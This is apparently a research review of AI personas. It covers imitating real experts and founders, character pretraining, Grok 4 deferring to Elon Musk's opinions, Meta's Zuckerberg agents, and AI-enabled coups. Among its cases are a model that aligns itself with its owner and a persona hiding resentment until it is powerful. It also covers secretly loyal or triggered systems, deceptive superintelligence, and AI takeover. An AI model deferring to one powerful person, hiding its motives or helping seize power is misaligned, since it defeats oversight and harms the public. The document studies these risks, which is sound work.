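Uncertainty here means how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The model is much less certain when it reads a dragon's summary as the Assistant than when it reads it as the pirate, so the pirate accepts the summary. Comparing the pirate with the dragon, who wrote the summary, predicted the pirate's judgement poorly. When G. tried each of the other personas in the Assistant's place, the Assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive personas.

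The pirate persona therefore seems to recognize its own writing partly by how it differs from the Assistant's. This is some evidence that prompted personas are adjustments to one default character rather than complete characters in themselves. But one-sentence summaries reveal mostly style, and Shakespeare was the only real person in the set. The evidence is also correlational, and the predictions of a rule based on these measures had a correlation of only 0.47 with the judgements of personas that G. had held out.

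### When one AI system imitates another

Training might link the parts of a persona differently than prompting does. Earlier work found that a model fine-tuned on 1,000 answers by a chatbot such as Claude often starts identifying itself as that chatbot. The answers come from the chatbot and also sound like it, so either fact could explain the new identity.

Researchers separated the two in 36 fine-tunes by having one AI system write as another. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 1,000 requests in the style of each of the others. The prompt either named the system to imitate or gave three anonymous samples of its answers. The researchers removed explicit references to identity, then fine-tuned three other models, the students, on each set of answers.

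The researchers measured style with a classifier that could tell the three systems' normal answers apart 82% of the time. They measured claimed identity by asking each student 22 questions about what it was, eight times each. The table compares these results with those from training on the same writer's normal answers.

| What the researchers measured | Average shift towards the imitated system |
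|---|---|
| Style of the training answers | +13.7 points |
| Style of the students' own answers | +10.6 points |
| Students' claims about which system they were | +0.3 points |

The students picked up the imitated system's style but still tended to claim to be the system that had actually written the answers. The 95% interval for the change in claimed identity was −1.6 to +2.2 points. Students claimed to be the actual writer 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers did. Students whose style changed most were no more likely than the others to claim the imitated identity.

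This is fairly good evidence that style and claimed identity depend on partly different features. The main doubt is that the imitations were incomplete. In 35 of the 36 cases, the classifier still attributed the largest share of the student's style to the actual writer, so the students could have been responding to traces of the writer that survived the imitation. Claimed identity also shifted substantially in one case, from Gemini to Claude, when DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on Gemini's imitations of Claude. The experiment did not measure values or skill.

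The result comes from AI systems, so applying it to human authors is an inference. An author's books are written by the author, not an imitator, and a model may represent chatbots' names differently from authors' names. The closest parallel would be if a developer had too little of Warren Buffett's writing and asked a chatbot to write more in his style. A model trained on that text might sound a little more like Buffett but still identify itself as the chatbot.

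The imitations of bloggers described earlier give this worry some support, since they were mostly in the model's own style. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that an authorship test scored only 0.63 at matching imitations to the right blogger's real writing, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A model can also claim a new identity without taking on new values. Marie Curie's persona had shown deep adoption with almost no value drift. Berczi and colleagues found the same with Spiral, a persona elicited by a short, recursive prompt. It scored 0.81 for identity adoption, yet the model refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 out of 100 on one test of alignment. Spiral has a distinctive voice but no notorious values for the model to adopt, so this result shows only that a change of identity need not make a model harmful.

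### Writing a character into pretraining

If a model's values can be separated from its skills, a developer doesn't have to take the values from an expert. The model could learn skills from everyone's text and values from a character the developer has written. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried this from the first step of training.

The researchers began with a constitution, a written statement of the values they wanted. Another language model read part of a training document and wrote a first-person reflection on it in light of the constitution. The researchers inserted the reflection into the document, after the same marker that would later open the assistant's turn in conversations. They did this for every document that a classifier rated harmful and for an equal amount of harmless text, about 10% of all documents in total. The reflections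 averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Some had reflections in their training data throughout pretraining, some only in its last stage and some not at all. All then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations written in the style of the reflections.

Models that saw reflections from the start of training followed the constitution best. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training, they also chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model and 19 points less often than a model that saw reflections only late in training. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. At a smaller scale (1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens), the gains on the dilemmas were only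 about 2 and 4 points, so the benefit may grow with scale. Seeing reflections only late in training was enough to make models resist attempts to extract harmful replies.

The models mostly kept their general capabilities, which supports the view that skill and values are separate features. The experiment shows that one can add values without losing general ability. But the reflections expressed moral views and never demonstrated expertise, so the experiment is weaker evidence on whether an expert's skill would survive a change of values. The researchers also inferred values from the probabilities the models gave to listed options, because models this small often hedged or refused when writing freely.

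Three further tests bear on how firmly the parts hold together:

- The gain on the dilemmas depended on what Minder and colleagues call persona binding. It appeared only when the post-training conversations resembled the reflections, so a model can learn a character's values and not use them as the Assistant.
- Removing the direction in the activations that controls refusal destroyed the models' resistance to harmful requests. Those trained with reflections from the start still kept their lead on values, so refusals and values seem to be partly separate.
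- Further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching weakened the values of every model and raised its compliance with one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored both.

The chemistry result is a warning for anyone who plans to install good values and then fine-tune on an expert's work, because the lessons weakened good values even though they contained no bad ones.

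### Teaching a model how AI systems behave

A related method gives the model descriptions of good conduct instead of reflections. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. When the AI in the documents chose well, the trained model picked the misaligned option in 9% of test questions, compared with 45% for an ordinary model. On topics the documents did not cover, the rates were 6% and 40%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 9% and 34%.

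The average score on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Like the reflections, the synthetic documents changed values much more than general ability. The identity here was AI assistants as a category, not an individual.

The two studies found different effects of timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the synthetic documents only in the last 10% of training, whereas in the study by Minder and colleagues, adding reflections late had no effect on the dilemma results. This may be because the synthetic documents showed AI systems in situations much like those in the test questions. Late training may be enough for a model to learn how an AI should act in familiar kinds of situations, while priorities that carry over to unfamiliar ones may take longer to learn. The difference could also come from the studies' different models, data and tests.

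In the discussion of *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a defender of the method argued that developers could tell the model that such stories are synthetic. The defender cited a 2025 finding by Slocum and colleagues that a document's creator and reliability made little difference to how well training on synthetic documents worked. If that finding also holds for values, labeling documents by author may not keep a model from absorbing the author's values, such as an investor's contempt for regulators.

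### Why not use a real person?

A reader asked why Synthetic Persona Pretraining used an invented character instead of a model of a real person. One of the researchers replied that a real person would be possible in principle, but that an invented character is easier to control because its creators can specify its values. With a real person, someone would also have to decide whose values to use and whether it is ethical to build one individual into a model. Psychologists have no complete way to measure a persona, and that person would bring moods, contradictions and changing views.

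The last point assumes something like the bundle hypothesis, though the researcher offered it as a reason for caution and had not tested it. There is also a practical obstacle, because the 3-billion-parameter models used about 51 million annotated documents. A person writing one reflection a minute, eight hours a day, would need nearly 300 years to write that many.

The reader suggested having a model of the person write the reflections, and mentioned Leo Tolstoy, whose diaries are already in the training data of most large models. The 36 fine-tunes are a reason to doubt this would work. The reflections might sound like Tolstoy and still carry traits of the system imitating him.

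### An experiment to decide between the hypotheses

None of these studies measured both a person's skill and that person's values in one model. An experiment could do so with pairs of experts who are about equally good at the same work but have different values, such as two investors with similar records, one of whom refuses to buy shares in arms makers. For each investor, the researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on the investor's technical analysis and another on the investor's moral and political writing. They would train further copies on the same amount of text by a mixture of other investors.

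They would then measure each copy's accuracy on investment problems newer than its training data, its style, its claimed identity, and its choices in dilemmas where the investor and the default Assistant would disagree. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) already scores professional and social roles in a similar way. It separately assesses how well a response embodies the role, its expert reasoning, and problems such as unsupported details and ignored instructions.

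If personas are bundles of skills and values, training on an investor's technical analysis should move the model towards that investor's choices in the dilemmas, and training on the investor's moral writing should improve the model's analysis. If skills and values are separate features, the technical text should mainly affect the model's analysis, and the moral writing should mainly affect its choices.

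If the model's values shifted after technical training, the cause would still be unclear, because technical work can contain opinions. The researchers would therefore also need to intervene on the values directly. Suppose the original model solves 40% of the problems and the copy trained on technical analysis solves 50%. The researchers then remove the direction in the copy's activations that tracks the investor's values. A score that stayed near 50% would be evidence that the skill and the values are separate features, while a fall back to 40% would be evidence that they are bundled. Removing random directions would show whether removing any direction harms the model. With a design like MANCELLE, the researchers could instead set the values through a separate channel.

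Including little-known investors would help explain any link between skill and values. A model can often recognise a famous writer from technical text alone, and might then draw on everything it has learned about that person, which it can't do for an unknown investor. If the model picked up only the famous investors' values from their technical work, it would probably be doing so by recognising them, and disguising the author might prevent this. If it also picked up unknown investors' values, the developer would have to remove those values from the text itself.

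The experiment requires an existing, measurable gain in skill, so the fine-tuned models of novelists are the most practical place to start. Many novelists have also left essays and interviews that record their values.

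## What are the risks of imitating powerful people?

Novelists may be the easiest people to test, but a company that wants an AI chief executive will probably ask for a model that imitates a famous founder. Even if the model represents skill and ambition separately, the two can still occur together in the people in its training data, and there is a statistical reason to expect this among people at the top of their field.

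### Imitating, deferring and obeying

A powerful person, such as a founder, can influence an AI system in several ways. The system might imitate the founder, doing what it predicts they would do in its place. It might defer to the founder, adopting their opinions but otherwise behaving as usual. Or it might obey the founder's instructions.

An AI system that faithfully imitates an ambitious person could be hard for anyone to control, including that person. Suppose a founder orders an AI system to sell a subsidiary. An obedient system arranges the sale. A deferential system looks up what the founder has said about selling companies, and may advise against the sale if the founder used to oppose such deals. A faithful imitation of the founder might refuse outright, because the founder has never willingly given up control of anything.

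A safeguard that stops a model from imitating powerful people may not stop it from obeying them. For example, activation capping, which keeps a model near its default character, could prevent it from behaving like a ruthless founder, but the model might still carry out the founder's orders if each one looked harmless.

### Why success selects for ambition

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 10,000 people, 10% are highly skilled and 10% are highly ambitious, and the two traits are independent. People with both traits have a 20% chance of reaching the top, people with only one have a 1% chance, and people with neither have none.

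| Traits | People | Chance of reaching the top | People at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and ambitious | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Skilled only | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Ambitious only | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 0% | 0 |

Of the 38 people at the top, 29 (76%) are ambitious, compared with 100 (10%) of the 1,000 skilled people. Prompting for one of the world's most successful founders therefore makes ambition very likely, even though skill and ambition are unrelated in the population. Prompting only for skill need not have this effect.

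The result depends heavily on how often skilled people reach the top without ambition. If skilled but unambitious people had a 10% chance of reaching the top instead of 1%, 90 of them would get there, and the ambitious share would fall to 29 out of 119, or 24%. Chess may be closer to this case, since a player's rating depends on winning games. A founder also has to want to run a company and keep control of it for years. The argument is therefore stronger for chief executives and politicians than for chess players or mathematicians.

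Asking for skill may not avoid the problem entirely, because models learn from text, and successful people write more and have more written about them. Suppose each person at the top accounts for 100 times as much text as anyone else. Ambitious people would then account for 54% of the text by or about skilled people, although they are only 10% of skilled people. A prompt for "a brilliant investor" could therefore elicit a good deal of ambition without mentioning success.

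Whether ambition is harmful depends largely on what a person will do to satisfy it. Forethought's research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) argues that people willing to seize power are more likely than others to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The note also suggests that whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on their respect for cooperation, property and the law. If so, people who become powerful may tend to be less restrained as well as more ambitious. For example, if two founders want the same future for their company, the one willing to break agreements might end up running it.

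Forethought presents this as rough work and gives no measurements of leaders' personalities, so the strength of the selection is a guess. A model may also exaggerate a founder's ambition, because it learns partly from the founder's public image.

### When the usual limits no longer apply

A founder's record shows how the founder behaved under limits, such as a board, the courts, competitors, and colleagues who could resign. Suppose a founder takes extra control in 20% of the decisions that allow it when a strong board is watching, but would do so in 60% without one. A model trained on the record might learn that the founder takes control 20% of the time, or that the founder takes control whenever the board is unlikely to object. Both descriptions fit the record, but the second implies that a model imitating the founder would take control more often if it answered to no board.

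Some people might behave better without these pressures. Forethought points out that people often mistreat others to get ahead, and that someone with secure power and plenty has less reason to. Simulating a founder's company with and without a board could show which pattern a model has learned, but not whether the real founder would behave that way. In the study by Park and colleagues, interviews did not help a model predict how ordinary people would act when money was at stake, and hardly anyone has a record of acting without limits.

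Copying also multiplies one person's influence. An illegal plan might need ten managers to cooperate, each with an even chance of agreeing. All ten would agree about once in 1,000 times if they decided independently, but half the time if they were copies of one person and always decided alike. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because they would see different information and a model's answers vary between runs.

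Copying a person also multiplies their honest mistakes. If an investor underestimates a certain kind of risk, a firm staffed by copies of that investor will underestimate it in every department. Copying a kinder person or using the default Assistant would not solve this, because those copies would also share the same blind spots.

### Asking for more than any human could do

A company might want an AI imitation of its founder to be better than the real founder. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) warn in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that asking for this can change who the model imitates. They treat a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world, and give the example of prompting it for an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the most likely source of such a game was two brilliant human players. By 2022, a strong enough game almost certainly came from a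 computer.

In the mixture formula, AI systems are among the possible authors, and asking for superhuman work raises their probability. Suppose people write 99% of the proofs on some subject and AI systems write 1%, but only one human proof in 100,000 meets the prompt's standard, compared with one AI proof in ten. The odds on a human author start at 99 to 1 and fall by a factor of 10,000, so the model should be about 99% confident that the author is an AI. If the prompt also included Einstein's name, and that name were 50 times as likely to appear on a human proof as on an AI one, the probability of an AI author would still be about two-thirds.

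This matters because the AI that the model predicts might have harmful goals, and the prediction can be dangerous even if the model isn't superhuman. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who is trying to act as a malign superintelligence would. Trusting that researcher's advice would be unwise, even though the researcher has only human abilities.

They add that some prompts are unsafe because they describe something too improbable. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a deceptive superintelligence already existing and being able to fake any evidence. If a prompt describes something that would happen naturally only once in a million times, the deceptive AI is about 100 times more likely to be the explanation.

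The experimental evidence in the paper is slight. GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". When asked for the author at the start of the article, it gave the name Sophia, so its own text may have led it to predict an AI author. But Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

In another example, they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The model replied that there was no single solution. When the title began with "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is a research group that works on the problem), the model wrote that the report presented a full solution, although the model had not found one. An expert's name could have the same effect, and a user who can't check the answer might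 mistake confidence for skill.

One proposed remedy is to ask the model for less. A developer would list prompts that demand increasingly impressive work, measure performance with each, and stop when performance stops improving. For chess, the prompts might ask the model to play as a club player, then a grandmaster, a world champion, and finally a player better than any human. If the model plays no better as a champion than as a grandmaster, the later prompts add risk without improving its play.

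Hubinger and colleagues also consider having the model predict only text from the past, when powerful AI systems were less likely to exist, and labelling training documents with their true dates and web addresses. A reliable label dating a document to the lifetime of Marie Curie, who died in 1934, would be strong evidence that an AI did not write it. But Curie could not have written advice on a present-day problem, so a user who asked for it would make the prompt improbable again.

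If a company ran itself by simulating interviews with Bill Gates, the simulated Gates might notice that his answers were running a company and conclude that he was in a simulation. It is unclear what he would do then. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a minor challenge and suggest keeping the scenario plausible, which would be difficult if the company needed hundreds of decisions a day.

This argument assumes that the model mainly predicts text. It is less certain for current assistants than for base models, because reinforcement learning rewards a correct solution regardless of who might plausibly have written it.

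### The case for imitating humans

Hubinger and colleagues still favour imitating people. They think text written only by humans, even unusual ones, is probably fairly safe to predict, but they call it highly unsafe to have a predictive model play an AI, as every chatbot does by default. They regard careful conditioning as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from a language model.

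Part of the appeal of imitating people is that we know roughly how much their values vary. Forethought makes this point by comparing a person who seizes power with an AI that does. Suppose we score values on a scale where higher is better, and people's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Future AI systems average 1, but their standard deviation is 2 because we know less about their values. If anyone scoring below −2 would seize power, 2.3% of people and 6.7% of AI systems would do so, with average scores of about −2.4 and −2.9 respectively. The AI systems that take over would therefore have worse values than the people who do, even though AI systems have better values on average.

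Forethought still leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, whereas evolution and everyday life have often rewarded people for selfishness. People are also more prone to sadism and revenge. Forethought cautions, however, that developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks, which reward productivity more than kindness. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation. The disagreement is mostly about what future AI systems will value, which nobody has been able to measure.

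For a company choosing a persona today, a human character is more reassuring than an AI whose goals are unknown, but less reassuring than the default Assistant, since models have expressed much worse values under some dictators' names. The claim that people are fairly safe to imitate is also about people in general, while a company that asks for a famous founder is choosing someone from the top row of the earlier table.

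A company choosing whom a model should imitate could look for evidence of restraint as well as success. George Washington gave up power voluntarily, which is better evidence of how he would use power than his battles are. But such examples are rare, and a model might learn Washington's legend more thoroughly than his actual character.

### Would a persona hold at superhuman ability?

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), predicts that a persona will fail once a system becomes more capable than any human, even if the persona selection model is correct. A base model's training data contains nothing written by a real superintelligence. If developers reward the model for solving mathematics and programming problems until it becomes superintelligent, its persona will have to deal with concepts that no human has ever had.

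A character's existing values may not cover the new questions it faces. The essay illustrates this with invented words, asking what a virtuous Claude of 2026 would think about "plorking humanity's greenge". People also face new questions as they learn, but they revise their values through experience and reflection. The essay predicts that training on mathematics and code will push a model's values somewhere else. A later comment by the author compares the two processes to a paintball and an arrow that different people shoot at the same wall in the dark, so that the arrow probably misses the paint.

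The essay is about Claude's character, which developers designed, but the same difficulty arises when a model imitates a real person. For example, Warren Buffett's letters show how he judges a company, but not how he would judge anything after becoming far more intelligent.

One commenter replied that people have no examples to follow either. If we made ourselves much more intelligent, we would also have to hope that our values survived the change. Taking this into account makes the comparison between people and AI fairer without reducing the risk from the AI.

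Another commenter doubted that anything would change suddenly when a model became superintelligent. They expected the motivations reinforced during training to mostly persist, which would let developers shape them beforehand. The commenter worried most about a persona that had always resented its work and stopped hiding this once it was powerful enough. That worry seems especially relevant to imitating ambitious people, since some of them cooperate only while others can stop them.

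The evidence on persistence is mixed. In the study by Minder and colleagues, chemistry lessons weakened the models' values, and a few safety examples restored them. But the models were small, and the lessons were brief compared with the training the essay describes.

Another reply is that reinforcement learning might produce an extremely good engineer without producing an alien one. If a model tries a problem 1,000 times and developers reinforce the best attempt, they are reinforcing something the persona could have written with enough luck, and they can do this repeatedly. This reply is weaker if the rewarded attempts share a harmful feature, such as cheating on the test, because training would make that more common too.

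Others argued that a persona doesn't need superhuman ability. Developers could build AI safety researchers at about human level, whose characters are well represented in the training data, and have them work out how to make more capable systems safe. This avoids most of the extrapolation and is close to the advice to ask for less. But developers would have to wait for the researchers' answer, and accept it even if it was that nobody should go further yet. The essay's author expects that developers would retrain a model that refused to continue.

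A commenter argued that an invented benevolent character exists only as an idea in its developers' heads, so a superintelligent model could notice gaps and contradictions in it and conclude that it isn't that character. Imitating a real person may reduce this risk, because a real person has a definite history and made definite choices, which leaves less to invent. But the model has only a partial record of these, and a model imitating Marie Curie could just as easily notice that it isn't her.

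### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, a chatbot that can search the web and Musk's social network, X. Users soon found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote in its visible reasoning that his stance could provide context, and answered "Israel".

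The behaviour was inconsistent. Another user reported that Grok had searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides, despite the one-word limit.

Grok's system prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, but did not tell it to consult Musk. Willison guessed that Grok treated Musk's opinion as relevant to its own because it could identify xAI as its builder and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI confirmed much of this in a statement on 15 July. The company said that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company".

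xAI responded by adding an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Two days before the statement, as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reported, the system prompt had already described the behaviour as undesirable and mentioned that a fix to the underlying model was in the works. A prompt can suppress a habit like this while leaving it in the weights.

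Grok was deferring to Musk, not speaking as him, and no instruction in its prompt required it to agree with him. The persona experiments did not test this way for a powerful person's values to enter a model's answers. Grok could infer from its maker's name alone whose opinion mattered, and then search for that opinion. Even a view that Musk had posted that morning, long after the model's training, could affect the answer.

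xAI described a similar failure in the same statement. When users asked for Grok's surname, which it doesn't have, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". In both cases Grok searched for an answer to a question about itself that its training had apparently left open. Giving a model a clearer character of its own might prevent this better than a list of people to ignore.

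The public examples of Grok consulting Musk come from a handful of conversations, so they don't show how often it happened. They also involve only his opinions, and looking up what Musk thinks about a war doesn't give a model his engineering skill or his ambitions.

### Mark Zuckerberg's agent and his double

Two AI projects at Meta involve its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but only one imitates him. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg was building a "CEO agent" to help him do his job. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO*, the agent was still in development and was helping him get information faster, including answers he would usually have to go through layers of people for. This agent works as his assistant, and the report doesn't describe it making decisions in his place.

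The imitation is a separate, animated character that can talk to employees and give them feedback. The Financial Times revealed it in April 2026, and The Irish Times republished the article as *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026). Meta was training the character on Zuckerberg's mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about company strategy, so that employees might feel more connected to him. The project was at an early stage, and Zuckerberg was helping to train and test the character himself.

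Zuckerberg's involvement could make this imitation more accurate than one based on public text, because he can supply private reasoning and correct mistakes. But according to the article, the character is meant to build a connection with staff, and it might do that with a convincing manner even if its judgement is poor. No published test shows whether its feedback matches what Zuckerberg would say.

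An inaccurate imitation could still have real authority. If the character criticises a proposal that Zuckerberg would have liked, the team might drop it without him ever hearing about it. Meta could measure the character's accuracy by having him review a random mix of its comments and his own without knowing which are which.

The CEO agent can get information to a leader faster, but it may also remove disagreement. Ottino and Uzzi (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, argue that the people who pass information up to a chief executive also challenge it by pointing out anomalies, questioning the premise, or remembering that the company tried the same thing three years ago. If the agent has learned from the leader's previous questions and assumptions, it may return a more persuasive version of what the leader already believes.

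An agent built to obey would then also have become deferential, much as Grok did, but without needing to search for its owner's opinions. Ottino and Uzzi recommend using AI as a sparring partner that makes the strongest case against the user's position. Their argument is about leaders' agents in general. One could test it by asking the same business question from the leader's account and from a new account, then comparing the number of objections in each answer.

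Meta's wider plans for AI show what else a leader can lose by replacing human staff. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a plan for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May 2026 but called off planning for a further round in November. By then, employees were in open revolt, internal data suggested that AI agents were not delivering the hoped-for productivity gains, and some investors were questioning the spending.

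It is unclear how much the revolt influenced the decision, but a leader whose staff were mostly AI agents might not face this kind of limit. The agents in the plan were ordinary workplace tools, not copies of Zuckerberg, so the case supports the argument about missing limits but is not evidence about imitation.

### AI that is loyal to one person

The most serious version of this problem is a leader who uses obedient AI systems to take over a country. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone attempting a coup needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the coup could fail if enough of them refused. AI systems loyal to one person could replace many of those people. A head of government might openly insist on this loyalty, or someone with access to the training process might build it in secretly.

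Such a system only needs to follow orders that a person in the same job might have refused; it need not imitate the leader or share the leader's ambition. In the earlier example, replacing all ten managers with obedient systems would raise the chance of full cooperation from one in 1,000 to near certainty, which is worse than replacing them with copies of one person who has doubts half the time.

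Deference to a leader could undermine the obvious defence, which is an AI system that refuses illegitimate orders from anyone, including its owner. A system that takes its views on legitimacy from the leader will tend to find the leader's orders legitimate, so it will fail to refuse them when refusal matters most. Grok's habit of consulting Musk's views was a long way from this, but xAI's account suggests that a model can start to align itself with its owner without being explicitly told to.

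Developers could test for open loyalty by giving a model the same questionable order from its owner, a stranger and a rival, and comparing how often it complies. Secret loyalty would be harder to find because it might appear only with the right trigger, just as the Hitler persona depended on formatting markers. Finding it might require access to the training data or the model's activations as well as its answers.

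In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that if an AI took over a country on someone's instructions and then handed over power, this would be evidence that alignment was working, because the AI would have done what its user wanted, even though everyone else would be living under a dictator. The commenter also thought that a human coup attempt would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI systems and couldn't easily use people to control them.
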